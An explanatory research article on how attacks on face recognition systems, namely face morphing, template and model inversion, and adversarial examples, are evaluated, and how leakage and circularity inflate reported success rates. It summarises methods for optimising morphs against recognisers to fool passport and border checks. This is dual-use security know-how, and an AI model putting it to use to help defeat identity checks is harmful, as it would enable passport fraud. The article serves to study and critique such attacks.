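# Data leakage and circularity in evaluating attacks on face recognition and other learned systems

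## How an attack is scored, and how information can leak into the score

A face recognition system compares photographs of faces and decides whether they show the same person. Border gates use such systems to check travellers against their passports, and researchers attack them to learn how easily someone could cheat them. The researchers usually report a success rate, the share of manipulated or artificial images that did what the attacker wanted. That rate depends on the attack, on what the researchers could see while they built it, and on what they used to judge the result. Evaluation leakage occurs when the attacker, the defender or the judge has information they would not have in the situation the test is meant to represent. Circularity occurs when the judge measures success with the same internal representation of faces that the attacker optimised against. Tests of voice recognition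 and image classifiers have the same problems.

### From a photograph to a match

A modern face recognition system is built around a neural network that turns a photograph into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding. Training pushes the embeddings of one person's photographs closer together and those of different people further apart. In *Vulnerability Analysis of Face Morphing Attacks from Landmarks and Generative Adversarial Networks*, Sarkar, Korshunov and colleagues (2020) took embeddings from the last fully connected layer of three public networks (FaceNet, VGG-Face and ArcFace).

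Write $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the embeddings of two photographs. Their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(x_1,x_2)=\frac{x_1\cdot x_2}{\|x_1\|\,\|x_2\|}.$$

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Some papers instead report cosine distance, which is one minus the similarity, so a low distance means a likely match.

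Similarity comes in degrees, while a border gate either opens or stays shut. The operator therefore picks a threshold $\tau$, and the system declares a match when the similarity exceeds it. A low threshold lets strangers through and a high one turns away the rightful holder. The false match rate (FMR) expresses the first danger:

$$\mathrm{FMR}(\tau)=\frac{\text{comparisons between different people that score above }\tau}{\text{all comparisons between different people}}.$$

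Its counterpart, the false non-match rate (FNMR), is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that the system wrongly rejects. Operators usually fix the FMR first, then choose the threshold that produces it. *Morphing Attack Potential* (Ferrara, Maltoni and colleagues, 2022) reports that the guidelines of Frontex, the European border agency, ask for an FMR of 0.1% and an FNMR below 5%. Ferrara and colleagues set thresholds for four public networks using 19,944 comparisons between different people. At an FMR of 0.1%, the twenty or so most similar pairs determined each threshold.

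The resulting thresholds ran from 0.041 for Dlib to 0.493 for ArcFace. A raw score of 0.3 is therefore below ArcFace's threshold but above FaceNet's, which was 0.264, so results on different networks are comparable only at the same FMR. Even then the comparison can mislead, because the networks differ in how many genuine comparisons they wrongly reject. At these thresholds, ArcFace rejected 6.0% of genuine comparisons on the test photographs, while the other three networks rejected between 27.5% and 31.4%. A system that rejects so many rightful holders will also reject many attackers, and Ferrara and colleagues warn that this makes the attack look weaker than it is.

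### The attacks

Morphing blends the faces of two or more people into one photograph. If a passport office accepts the picture, each of them may be able to travel on the same passport. According to Biometric Update's *Morphing attack detection for face biometric spoofs needs more generalization datasets*, Slovenian police reported in 2021 that they had seen more than 40 cases in which a paid service used morphed photographs to obtain Slovenian passports for Albanians who wanted to travel to Canada.

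Two other attacks run recognition backwards. Template inversion reconstructs a face from an embedding, such as one stolen from a database. Model inversion uses a trained model to try to recover what the people in its private training data look like. The target is often a classifier, which assigns a photograph to one person on a fixed list, and the attacker searches for an image that the classifier assigns to a chosen person with high confidence.

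Adversarial examples are inputs on which a model and a human observer disagree. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two types. In Type II, the familiar one, the attacker changes an image too slightly for a person to notice, but the model's answer changes. In Type I, the attacker changes the image so much that a person would see something else, but the model's answer stays the same.

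These techniques combine. Colbois, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024), in *Approximating Optimal Morphing Attacks using Template Inversion*, make morphs by computing the embedding that an ideal morph would have and then inverting it into a picture. With embeddings scaled to length 1 and cosine distance as the measure, the embedding with the smallest total distance to both people is simply their rescaled sum:

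$$x^*=\frac{x_1+x_2}{\|x_1+x_2\|}.$$

If the two faces have cosine similarity $c$, then $x^*$ has similarity $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ with each of them. For two unrelated people, $c is near 0$, so this similarity is about 0.71. An image with exactly this embedding would therefore be close to both people in the embedding space of the network that supplied $x_1$ and $x_2$. A different network computes different embeddings, so the formula does not guarantee that the image would be close to both people in that network's space.

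### Turning attempts into a rate

The basic attack success rate is a count. For $N$ attack samples $a_1,\dots,a_N$ and an evaluator $E$, by which is meant whatever decides that an attack succeeded,

$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[E\text{ counts }a_i\text{ as a success}\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The attack's strength and the evaluator's judgement both enter the sum, and the final percentage does not separate them.

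Morphs need a stricter count. The international standard for attacks on biometric sensors counts matches for one person per attack, whereas a morph is useful only if everyone who contributed to it can pass. Scherhag, Nautsch and colleagues (2017), in *Biometric Systems under Morphing Attacks*, therefore proposed the Mated Morph Presentation Match Rate (MMPMR):

$$\mathrm{MMPMR}(\tau)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\Big[\min_{n=1,\dots,N_m}S_m^n>\tau\Big].$$

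$M$ is the number of morphs, $N_m$ is the number of people in morph $m$, and $S_m^n$ is the similarity between that morph and a photograph of its $n$-th contributor. The minimum is the morph's similarity to the contributor it resembles least. A morph that scores 0.62 with one contributor and 0.41 with the other fails at a threshold of 0.5 because only the lower score counts.

The formula assumes one test photograph per person. When researchers have several, they use one of two extensions from the same paper. MinMax-MMPMR counts a morph as successful if it matches at least one photograph of each contributor. ProdAvg-MMPMR multiplies the contributors' individual acceptance rates. If four of one person's ten photographs match and five of the other's ten do, the morph contributes 1 to MinMax-MMPMR and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to ProdAvg-MMPMR. Scherhag and colleagues caution that MinMax-MMPMR inflates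 acceptance when there are many photographs per person, since each extra photograph is another chance to match.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2022), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, plots MMPMR against FNMR for recently submitted algorithms at a strict FMR of one in 10,000. The algorithms that made fewer errors on ordinary photographs tended to accept more morphs. To be accurate, an algorithm has to tolerate changes such as a new hairstyle or ten years of aging, and a morph exploits the same tolerance.

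### Surrogate, target and evaluator

Every test of an attack involves three roles. The target model is the system the attack is meant to defeat. The surrogate model is the one the attacker optimises against while building the attack. The evaluator determines whether the attack succeeded, and may be the target itself, another model or a panel of human raters. The three roles can be filled by a single network or by three unrelated ones.

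The usual label for a test depends on what the attacker knows about the target. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's internals, including all its parameters, and can follow gradients through it. In a black-box attack, those internals are hidden. The label describes a pairing of surrogate and target, so the same method can be white-box against one target and black-box against another. Colbois and colleagues had full access to every network they inverted, but the morphs they made from one network were black-box attacks when tested on another. They treat an older method, MIPGAN, the same way. It uses ArcFace while generating a morph, so it is a white-box attack on ArcFace and a black-box attack on any other system.

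The most obvious link between two roles is shared weights, as when the surrogate and target are the same network. Models with different weights can still share training data, and therefore the same weaknesses on the same people. They can also share an architecture or a loss function, the formula that training minimises. The loss function determines which differences between faces the network learns to respond to. Ho and colleagues cite earlier findings that adversarial examples often carry over between models of different architecture when they learned a similar task from similar data. A different architecture alone is therefore weak evidence that two models are independent.

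Information can also leak through the test subjects. Scherhag and colleagues say that a morph should not be compared with the photographs used to make it, because such a comparison ignores how much a face varies from one picture to the next. They also say that systems that detect morphs should be trained and tested on strictly separate subjects. This takes more care than usual because every morph combines at least two people, each of whom may appear in several other morphs.

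Information can also leak into the score when the threshold is chosen from the test data. Sarkar and colleagues tested on each dataset in full and set the threshold using the genuine photographs in it, reasoning that pre-trained networks need no separate development data. Colbois and colleagues set their threshold on the FRGC dataset and also applied it to morphs from another dataset, FRLL. This is closer to the situation of an operator, who has to choose a threshold before the travellers arrive.

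Recognition models can also influence the test material before scoring starts. Ngan and colleagues produced 40,799 morphs and kept the 21,393 that fooled every one of several face matchers at an FMR of 0.1%. This selection makes sense for their question, which was how well a detector finds morphs that are dangerous in practice. If they had also reported how many of the remaining morphs fool those same matchers on the same comparisons, the answer would have been 100% by construction.

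### Two errors

Shared components make a test misleading only when the sharing has already determined what the test is reported to show. This happens in two quite different ways.

One error is to use the target network itself as the surrogate while describing an attacker who could not have had access to it. Colbois and colleagues acknowledge that full access to the attacked network is "unrealistic", since a real system would probably be private. Their morphs were somewhat less effective on networks they had not inverted, though success stayed at a level they call concerning. Calling full access unrealistic is reasonable for a government's proprietary matcher but less so for an operator who installs a public network, because anyone can download that network's weights and optimise against them. A white-box score validly measures what a fully informed attacker could do, but it is an error to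 quote it as the risk from an outsider.

The other error concerns judgement, and it survives even when the attacker's access is entirely realistic. The evaluator makes the same mistakes as the target, while the claim is about something outside both. Model inversion shows how this comes about. A typical attack uses a generator $G$, a network that produces realistic faces from a vector $w$, and searches for the vector that minimises

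$$-\log P_T\big(y\mid G(w)\big)+\lambda\,L_{\text{prior}}(w).$$

The first term falls as the target model $T$ grows more confident that the picture shows person $y$. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the picture plausible as a face. The objective depends on the real appearance of $y$ only through what $T$ has learned, so the search can end at a natural-looking face that $T$ confidently assigns to $y$ but that looks nothing like $y$.

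Researchers have long guarded against this by handing the pictures to a separate evaluation model $E$. In the standard procedure, however, $E$ has learned the same task from the same private photographs as $T$. Ho and colleagues write the resulting failure as three conditions on a reconstruction $x^r$:

$$T(x^r)=y,\qquad E(x^r)=y,\qquad O(x^r)\neq O(x_y).$$

$O$ is an ideal judge of identity, approximated in practice by human perception, and $x_y$ is a real photograph of the person. The first and third conditions together define a Type I adversarial example, and the second is that the example also transfers to the evaluator. The standard procedure counts such a picture as a success, and Ho and colleagues find that this happens often enough to inflate published results badly.

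There was a practical reason for the arrangement. A classifier cannot recognise a private individual it has never seen, so an evaluator of this kind must train on that individual's photographs. But human raters, or a general-purpose model given the reconstruction alongside real photographs of the person, can judge the resemblance without having learned the target's classification task.

Independence of this kind matters much less for a morph. Someone who attacks an automatic border gate wants it to open, so if the deployed system accepts both contributors, the attack has worked, whatever people think of the likeness. Using the target as evaluator is therefore not circular, as long as the claim is only about that system. The same applies to a reconstruction used to log in as somebody else. But most worries about inversion are about privacy. A stranger could look at the picture and learn what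 a person in the training data looks like. The target's acceptance is then only an indirect sign of success, and the attacker has deliberately optimised for it.

Morphs partly share this problem, because a person often inspects the photograph before it reaches a gate. Scherhag and colleagues describe weighting the blend towards the accomplice who applies for the passport, so that the official sees a good likeness while the gate still accepts the criminal later. The most effective morphs in the experiments of Colbois and colleagues were blurry outside the face, which they concede a passport official might easily notice. An MMPMR measures how well such an attack works on the machine, but not on the official.

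### The wider notion of data leakage

Both errors are examples of a problem well known in statistics and computer science. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the quantity to be predicted that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". The word "legitimately" is essential because the same information can be fair to use in one task and a leak in another. The paper's remedy includes keeping the material for learning separate from the material for prediction, which it calls a learn-predict separation.

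Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe leakage as a spurious relationship between inputs and outcome that arises from how the data are collected, sampled or prepared, and that is absent from the situation the scientific claim is about. Leakage usually makes performance look better than it is. They found 22 papers that document the problem in 17 fields, affecting 294 studies, and regard this as a lower bound. A table in their 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, includes a review of computer security research in which all 30 papers examined had pitfalls, leakage among them.

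Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types under three headings. Under the first, training and test data are not cleanly separated. Under the second, the model uses inputs that it should not have, as when a study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. Under the third, the test data come from a different population than the one the claim is about. The third heading includes dependence between training and test samples, which counts as leakage unless the claim concerns a population with the same dependence. For example, if different images of one patient appear in both training and test data, the result is weak evidence about new patients, but it can be sound evidence about patients in the training data. The same qualification applies to attacks. Testing a morph on the surrogate used to make it can give sound evidence about that surrogate, but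 it gives little evidence about unknown systems.

The error of access fits these definitions, since the attacker has information that the claimed attacker would lack. The error of judgement fits less well. An evaluator that accepts pictures which do not resemble the person is a poor measure of resemblance, and Kapoor and Narayanan list a poor proxy for the phenomenon under study as a problem of data quality, separate from leakage. The error still belongs with leakage because the evaluator is a poor measure specifically on the images that the attacker found, and this happens because what it learned overlaps with what the attacker optimised against. A merely noisy evaluator would err in both directions, with no particular tendency to favour the attack.

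Two similar terms mean something different from data leakage. Ho and colleagues use "privacy leakage" for the private information that an attacker extracts from a trained model, which is a property of the model that the tests try to measure. "Identity leakage" usually refers to traces of a person's identity that remain in an image or a set of features after an attempt to remove them, for example by anonymisation. An evaluation can be flawless even if the model leaks a great deal of private information. If the evaluation is flawed, it can report a serious privacy leak even though the attacker recovered the wrong face.

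## Face morphs made with the recognition model that scores them

The oldest way to make a morph uses no recognition model. Software finds corresponding points on two faces, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and joins them into a mesh of triangles on each face. It then warps both meshes to an average shape and blends the pixels inside each triangle. The resulting landmark morphs often have ghostly edges around the eyes, nostrils and hair, where the two faces do not line up, but recognition systems readily accept them. Sarkar, Korshunov and colleagues (2022), in *Are GAN-based Morphs Threatening Face Recognition?*, suggest that this is because the blended picture still contains pixels from both people.

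Newer methods generate the morph with a neural network. A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a list of numbers, the latent vector, into an image. The attacker finds the latent vector that best reproduces each source photograph, averages the two vectors and feeds the result back into the network. StyleGAN, the usual choice, has two spaces in which to average. In the W space, a face is one vector of 512 numbers. In the W+ space, it is 18 such vectors, one per layer, so it can reproduce a photograph more closely. Neither version uses a face recogniser, and the average may be a convincing portrait of a third person. Sarkar and colleagues found that FaceNet accepted 83.3% of one type of landmark morph made from the FRLL photographs, but only 5.9% of StyleGAN morphs averaged in W.

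Zhang, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *MIPGAN*, addressed this weakness by adding a recogniser. MIPGAN starts from the averaged latent vector and adjusts it over 150 steps to reduce a weighted sum of four penalties. Two of the penalties keep the picture sharp and similar in structure to the sources. The other two depend on ArcFace. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the ArcFace embeddings of the sources and $v_M$ is that of the morph, they are

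$$L_{\text{identity}}=\frac{[1-\cos(v_1,v_M)]+[1-\cos(v_2,v_M)]}{2},$$

$$L_{\text{difference}}=\big|\cos(v_1,v_M)-\cos(v_2,v_M)\big|.$$

The identity loss falls as the morph becomes more similar to both people. The difference loss grows when the morph resembles one of them more than the other.

The recogniser plays an even larger part in inversion-based morphing. The decoder of Colbois and colleagues, which generates the image, receives only the average of the two embeddings. All its information about the face therefore comes from the recogniser, and the decoder has to fill in the background, pose and hair.

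### The embedding halfway between two people

The target of inversion is the rescaled sum from the previous section, $x^*=(x_1+x_2)/\|x_1+x_2\|$. A short argument shows that no other embedding can do better. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ have length 1 and cosine similarity $c$, and let $x$ be any other embedding of length 1. Then

$$\min(x\cdot x_1,\;x\cdot x_2)\;\le\;\frac{x\cdot(x_1+x_2)}{2}\;\le\;\frac{\|x_1+x_2\|}{2}=\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}.$$

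The first step holds because the smaller of two numbers is never above their average. The second holds because a vector of length 1 has its largest dot product with $x_1+x_2$ when it points in the same direction. The last step follows from $\|x_1+x_2\|^2=2+2c$. The embedding $x^*$ reaches the bound exactly, since

$$x_1\cdot x^*=\frac{1+c}{\sqrt{2+2c}}=\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}},$$

and the same calculation works for $x_2$.

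Colbois and colleagues minimise the sum of the distances to the two sources, while *Worst-Case Morphs* (Kelly, Spreeuwers and Veldhuis, 2021) minimises the larger of the two distances. With cosine distance, both definitions select $x^*$, which lies at an angle of $\theta/2$ from each source if the sources are $\theta$ apart. The second definition corresponds more directly to MMPMR, which counts only the lower of a morph's two similarities to the sources.

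MIPGAN aims at the same point by a different route. For embeddings of length 1, its identity loss can be rewritten as

$$L_{\text{identity}}=1-\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}\,\cos(v_M,x^*),$$

so reducing the loss means moving the morph's embedding towards $x^*$.

Suppose two people have a cosine similarity of 0.1 and a system declares a match above 0.3, so it would not mistake them for each other. The embedding halfway between them still has a similarity of $\sqrt{0.55}\approx 0.74$ with each, far above the threshold. $x^*$ would fail at 0.3 only if the sources had a similarity below −0.82, which means almost opposite embeddings. Kelly and colleagues checked this by scoring the halfway embeddings without generating images. At an FMR below 0.1%, the MMPMR was 100% on all three networks they tried.

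An actual attack loses some of this margin. The decoded picture does not land exactly on $x^*$, and the gate compares the morph with a new photograph of each person, not with the source. Let $r$ be the cosine between the picture's embedding and $x^*$, and let $s$ be the cosine between a person's source photograph and the new one. If the two errors point in unrelated directions, the gate sees a similarity of about

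$$r\,s\,\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}.$$

With $c=0.1$ and $s=0.6$, the morph passes at a threshold of 0.3 as long as $r$ exceeds 0.67, so the decoder can be quite inaccurate. A test on the inverted network therefore mostly measures how faithfully the decoder reproduces a point that is already known to pass. Colbois and colleagues tested two decoders against ArcFace, both starting from the same ArcFace embeddings, and 89.88% of one decoder's morphs succeeded but only 42.76% of the other's.

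### Exchanging ArcFace and ElasticFace

Colbois and colleagues trained decoders for ArcFace and for ElasticFace, another public recogniser, and tested all the morphs on both recognisers to find out how much of an attack's success depends on the inverted network. Their base inversion produces images of 112 by 112 pixels. Their GAN inversion maps an embedding into StyleGAN's W space, which yields realistic portraits at 1024 by 1024 pixels but reproduces identity less accurately. They trained all the decoders on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, and made the morphs from two other collections, FRGC and FRLL. They set the threshold to give an FMR of 0.1% on a standard FRGC protocol.

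They report both MinMax-MMPMR and ProdAvg-MMPMR. Let $S_m^{n,i}$ be the similarity between morph $m$ and photograph $i$ of contributor $n$, who has $I_n$ photographs. Then

$$\text{MinMax-MMPMR}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\Big[\min_n\max_i S_m^{n,i}>\tau\Big],$$

$$\text{ProdAvg-MMPMR}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\prod_n\frac{1}{I_n}\sum_{i=1}^{I_n}\mathbf{1}\big[S_m^{n,i}>\tau\big].$$

ProdAvg estimates the chance that both contributors pass when each presents one randomly chosen photograph. The FRGC results below are percentages, with MinMax first and ProdAvg second.

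| Morphing method | Recogniser used to make the morph | Tested on ArcFace | Tested on ElasticFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, W | none | 4.32 / 1.44 | 10.19 / 3.56 |
| StyleGAN, W+ | none | 60.10 / 39.97 | 67.63 / 48.90 |
| MIPGAN | ArcFace | 73.22 / 54.77 | 75.80 / 60.10 |
| Base inversion | ArcFace | 89.88 / 74.76 | 75.09 / 58.25 |
| Base inversion | ElasticFace | 79.65 / 61.46 | 87.78 / 74.58 |
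| GAN inversion | ArcFace | 42.76 / 22.81 | 28.20 / 14.73 |
| GAN inversion | ElasticFace | 16.46 / 5.85 | 28.88 / 14.52 |

Base inversion of ArcFace loses about 15 points when the target changes to ElasticFace, while MIPGAN, which also optimises against ArcFace, appears to gain 2.6 points. ElasticFace also accepts more of the StyleGAN morphs, which are made without a recogniser, so it is easier to fool with this sort of picture. The raw columns mix that general weakness with whatever the attack gained from access to ArcFace, so MIPGAN's higher score on ElasticFace doesn't show that the identity loss gave it no special advantage on ArcFace.

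Subtracting the W+ result from each column gives a rough correction. On MinMax, ArcFace inversion beats W+ by 29.8 points when ArcFace scores the morphs and by 7.5 when ElasticFace does. MIPGAN beats W+ by 13.1 and 8.2 points. So ArcFace inversion loses about three quarters of its advantage on ElasticFace, and MIPGAN loses more than a third. ElasticFace inversion keeps an advantage of about 20 points on both networks. The ProdAvg results are similar, with ArcFace inversion ahead of W+ by 34.8 points on ArcFace and 9.4 on ElasticFace.

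However, percentage points become harder to gain as a rate approaches 100%, and W+ is closer to that limit on ElasticFace (32 points below) than on ArcFace (40 points below). ElasticFace inversion closes 62% of the remaining gap on its own network and 49% on ArcFace, so it seems to have some advantage on its own network that the difference in points doesn't show. ArcFace inversion closes 75% of the gap on its own network and 23% on ElasticFace, so the main finding holds on either scale.

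Comparing two attacks on the same target removes the effect of one target being weaker overall. The ArcFace decoder outperforms the ElasticFace decoder by 10.2 points on ArcFace, while the ElasticFace decoder does better by 12.7 points on ElasticFace. These differences still depend partly on decoder quality, since one decoder may be better trained.

This probably explains an exception on FRLL, where GAN inversion of ArcFace succeeded against ElasticFace in 41.93% of cases, while GAN inversion of ElasticFace itself succeeded in only 37.46%. The ArcFace version was the stronger attack overall, with 51.58% on ArcFace, compared with 17.19% for the ElasticFace version. Each version still did better on its own network than on the other, even though the two networks differ in how easily they are fooled. Averaged over the two targets, the version that inverted the target network was ahead by 15 percentage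 points. The exception is also small, and it roughly halved when the same group reported GAN inversion of ArcFace again in 2025, with a success rate of 39.74% against ElasticFace on FRLL.

An attack's strength depends on more than access to the target's internals. Colbois and colleagues emphasise that base inversion of ElasticFace beat MIPGAN on ArcFace, by 79.65% to 73.22%, although only MIPGAN had used ArcFace to make its morphs. All these results concern transfer between two networks trained with margin losses, which force different people's embeddings apart by a fixed or variable amount. A less closely related network might accept fewer of the morphs.

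### A landmark baseline and a cleaner experiment

*3D Face Morph Generation Using Geometry-Aware Template Inversion* (Otroshi Shahreza, Colbois and Marcel, 2025) used the same protocol and added landmark morphs, a second baseline made without a recogniser. Landmark morphs scored 84.97% on ArcFace and 87.58% on ElasticFace on the FRGC pairs, so the two networks differ by 2.6 points on these morphs, compared with 7.5 for W+.

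Using landmark morphs instead of W+ as the baseline hardly changes the conclusion about ArcFace inversion, which is 4.9 points better than landmark morphs on ArcFace and 12.5 points worse on ElasticFace. The choice matters much more for MIPGAN, which is 11.8 points worse than landmark morphs on both networks. The relative advantage on ArcFace that MIPGAN showed in the comparison with W+ therefore disappears. A baseline corrects for a network's general weakness only if the network is vulnerable to the baseline and the attack for similar reasons. W+ is arguably the fairer baseline for MIPGAN because both generate images with StyleGAN, but a five-point effect that depends on the choice of baseline is weak evidence.

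One experiment in the same work needs no baseline from another method. It uses a decoder that builds a three-dimensional model of a face from an embedding and can render it from any angle. Used directly on $x^*$, the decoder was inaccurate. Only 13.65% of its FRGC morphs fooled ArcFace, and 12.10% fooled ElasticFace. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues then adjusted the decoder's input for 100 steps to move the ArcFace embedding of the picture closer to $x^*$, and changed nothing else. Success rose to 73.66% on ArcFace but only to 43.59% on ElasticFace.

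The two starting rates were so close that the gains can be compared directly. Optimising against ArcFace added 60 points on ArcFace and 31 on ElasticFace, so about half of the improvement carried over. On FRLL it added 73 and 48 points, so about two thirds carried over. Some of the changes must therefore raise the morph's similarity to both people on more than one network. The rest of the gain was specific to ArcFace, and anyone testing on ArcFace alone would have credited that to the attack as well.

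The 2025 results also make the comparison with earlier methods in Colbois and colleagues out of date, as their tables had left out landmark morphs. Landmark blending takes 0.26 seconds per morph and needs no recogniser, but it beat every deep-learning method on ElasticFace. On ArcFace, only base inversion beat it, and base inversion had used ArcFace to make its morphs.

### Worst-case morphs

Kelly and colleagues had used inversion earlier, with a much larger drop in performance on unfamiliar networks. Their recogniser was MobileFaceNet, a compact model with embeddings of 128 numbers. They assumed that an embedding does not contain enough information to draw a complete photograph, so they also gave their decoder a compressed description of the first person's picture. They trained the decoder to produce an image whose pixels resembled the first person's photograph and whose MobileFaceNet embedding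 was close to $x^*$. The result looks like one person to a human observer, for example the accomplice who applies for the passport, while MobileFaceNet treats it as a blend of both.

They trained the decoder on 18,143 photographs and made morphs from 506 pairs of similar-looking people who were not in the training set. Kelly and colleagues obtained these MMPMRs, in per cent:

| Morphs | MobileFaceNet | VGG16 | ArcFace |
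|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark | 97.3 | 63.0 | 85.4 |
| MIPGAN | 96.3 | 65.0 | 66.3 |
| Approximate worst case | 100.0 | 33.6 | 47.9 |
| The same after 200 further steps | 100.0 | 43.1 | 61.1 |

The approximate worst-case morphs are the strongest attack on the network that guided them but the weakest on the two others. The original version falls 29 points short of landmark morphs on VGG16 and 38 points short on ArcFace. Anyone who tested only on the guiding network would have concluded instead that the worst-case morphs are more dangerous to an unknown system than landmark morphs.

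The last row shows the effect of further optimisation. Kelly and colleagues froze the decoder and adjusted its input embedding separately for each morph. Over the first 200 steps, this helped on VGG16 and ArcFace as well as on MobileFaceNet. After that, the morphs' scores kept improving on MobileFaceNet but not on the other networks. The success rate on MobileFaceNet had been 100% from the start, so it could not have shown when the extra steps stopped helping against the other networks.

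Colbois and colleagues describe the method as adding an imperceptible signal from the second person to the first person's picture. If so, these morphs resemble Type II adversarial examples, which may also explain why they transferred worse than the morphs of Colbois and colleagues. The decoder that made the latter had no picture of the first person to copy, so it had to put the blend into the visible face. The comparison does not prove this explanation, because the two groups used different pairs and targets.

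The paper's table labels ArcFace as a black box. This is correct for the worst-case morphs, which were made without ArcFace, but not for MIPGAN, which uses ArcFace in its loss. Even so, MIPGAN does only 1.3 points better on ArcFace than on VGG16, and on ArcFace it does much worse than landmark morphs. As in the 2025 landmark comparison, using ArcFace in the loss gives MIPGAN at most a modest advantage on ArcFace.

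### When the recogniser in MIPGAN's loss changes

The original MIPGAN experiments allow a similar check. Zhang and colleagues compared their morphs with earlier StyleGAN morphs, made without an identity loss, on five recognition systems at an FMR of 0.1%. The first variant of MIPGAN raised the MMPMR from 72.80% to 94.45% on ArcFace, from 64.92% to 79.61% on VGGFace2 and from 85.12% to 95.68% on LCNN-29. Of these three, ArcFace had the largest gain, as one would expect if the loss favoured it. But the gain was 29.7 points on one commercial system and only 8.2 points on the other.

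Zhang and colleagues conclude that ArcFace was the most vulnerable of the five systems. The identity loss cannot be the main reason for ArcFace's high scores, because ArcFace also accepted 99.68% of one set of landmark morphs. MIPGAN's gains cannot all be attributed to the identity loss either, since the method also added the penalties for image quality and structure. A version with those penalties but without ArcFace would have separated the two effects.

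Sarkar and colleagues rebuilt the second variant of MIPGAN in the W space and replaced ArcFace in the loss with a VGGFace network. On FRLL, the rate for these morphs was 47.2% on FaceNet, 32.0% on ArcFace and 15.9% on VGG-Face, compared with 5.9%, 9.8% and 3.0% for plain StyleGAN morphs. The smallest gain, 12.9 percentage points, was on VGG-Face, which shares its name with the network in the loss.

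Two facts make this less surprising. First, VGG-Face was hard to fool with any kind of morph. It accepted only 39.7% of the landmark morphs, while FaceNet accepted 83.3% of the same morphs. Second, the VGG network in the loss has a ResNet-50 architecture, while the one under attack has an older design. A shared label is a reason to check two networks for overlap, but it does not establish that they have the same weights or respond to the same features.

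Sarkar and colleagues also tested ISV, a system with no neural network that models the statistics of small patches of a face. The identity loss brought little benefit against it. ISV accepted 9.2% of plain StyleGAN morphs and 3.6% of MIPGAN morphs on FRLL, and 2.7% and 7.3% on the older FERET collection. On the three neural networks, the identity loss raised acceptance by about 12 to 41 percentage points. This is one system and two sets of faces, but it suggests that what transfers between neural recognisers is partly something they share, not only resemblance to the two people.

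### Diffusion morphs

In 2023, researchers began to replace GANs with diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing a little at each step. The first methods again made morphs without using the recogniser. Blasingame and Liu (2023), in *Leveraging Diffusion For Strong and High Quality Face Morphing Attacks*, encode each face in two parts, a description of its content and a noise pattern from which the model can rebuild the details. They average each part across the faces and use the model to generate the morph from the averages.

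Damer, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *MorDIFF*, used the same kind of model and tested the morphs on ElasticFace, CurricularFace, MixFaceNet and PocketNet. At an FMR of 0.1%, the success rates were between 94.8% and 96.8%, compared with 84.5% to 90.0% for the first variant of MIPGAN on the same pairs of people. None of the four networks is the ArcFace model in MIPGAN's loss, so the comparison tests how well MIPGAN transfers. MorDIFF, which has no recogniser in its generator, had a higher success rate on every network. The only overlap was that Damer and colleagues chose the pairs with ElasticFace, but they used the same pairs for all the methods, and MorDIFF's success rate was lowest on ElasticFace.

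Zhang, Ramachandra and colleagues soon brought back the identity loss in *Morph-PIPE*. They point out that the midpoint between two latent codes need not be the midpoint between two identities. Their method generates 21 morphs for each pair, with blending weights from 0 to 1, and keeps the one with the best combination of MIPGAN's identity and difference losses according to ArcFace. They then test the method on ArcFace, Dlib, FaceNet and VGG-Face. ArcFace is therefore used for both selection and evaluation, although they note that the two ArcFace networks are different models.

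Choosing from 21 pictures gives the attacker far less opportunity to exploit a quirk of ArcFace than adjusting thousands of numbers by gradient, and all the candidates lie on the ordinary path from one face to the other. The metric also gives some protection against such quirks. Morphing attack potential, introduced by Ferrara and colleagues, is the share of morphs that match each contributor in at least $r$ attempts on at least $c$ systems. A morph that fools only ArcFace counts when $c=1$ but not when $c$ is 2 or more. Morph-PIPE did at least as well as MorDIFF for every combination of $r$ and $c$, so its improvement cannot come from ArcFace alone.

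On the same test, however, Morph-PIPE was weaker than the second variant of MIPGAN, the opposite of what the results of Damer and colleagues would suggest. The recognition models used for scoring now included an ArcFace model, and the faces came from FRGC, to which MIPGAN's creators had adapted its generator. Either could have helped MIPGAN, and the published comparison does not separate their effects.

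Blasingame and Liu (2024), in *AdjointDEIS*, bring full gradient optimisation to diffusion. The attacker wants to know how to change the starting noise so that the finished face comes closer to both people, but a change in the noise passes through every denoising step before it affects the picture. Tracing the effect directly means storing every intermediate state. AdjointDEIS treats the denoising process as a differential equation and solves a second equation that carries the gradient back from the finished picture to the noise:

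$$\frac{d\mathbf a}{dt}=-\mathbf a^{\top}\frac{\partial \mathbf f}{\partial \mathbf x},\qquad \mathbf a(0)=\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial \mathbf x_0}.$$

Here $\mathbf f$ describes how the picture $\mathbf x$ changes during denoising, $\mathbf x_0$ is the finished picture, $\mathcal L$ is the loss and $\mathbf a$ is the gradient at each stage. For morphing, the loss comes from ArcFace, and AdaFace, ArcFace and ElasticFace score the morphs. This attacker can adjust the whole noise pattern against ArcFace, much as Kelly and colleagues could adjust their morphs against MobileFaceNet. The AdaFace and ElasticFace results are therefore relevant to attacks on an unknown system, while the ArcFace result applies to an attacker who has the target model.

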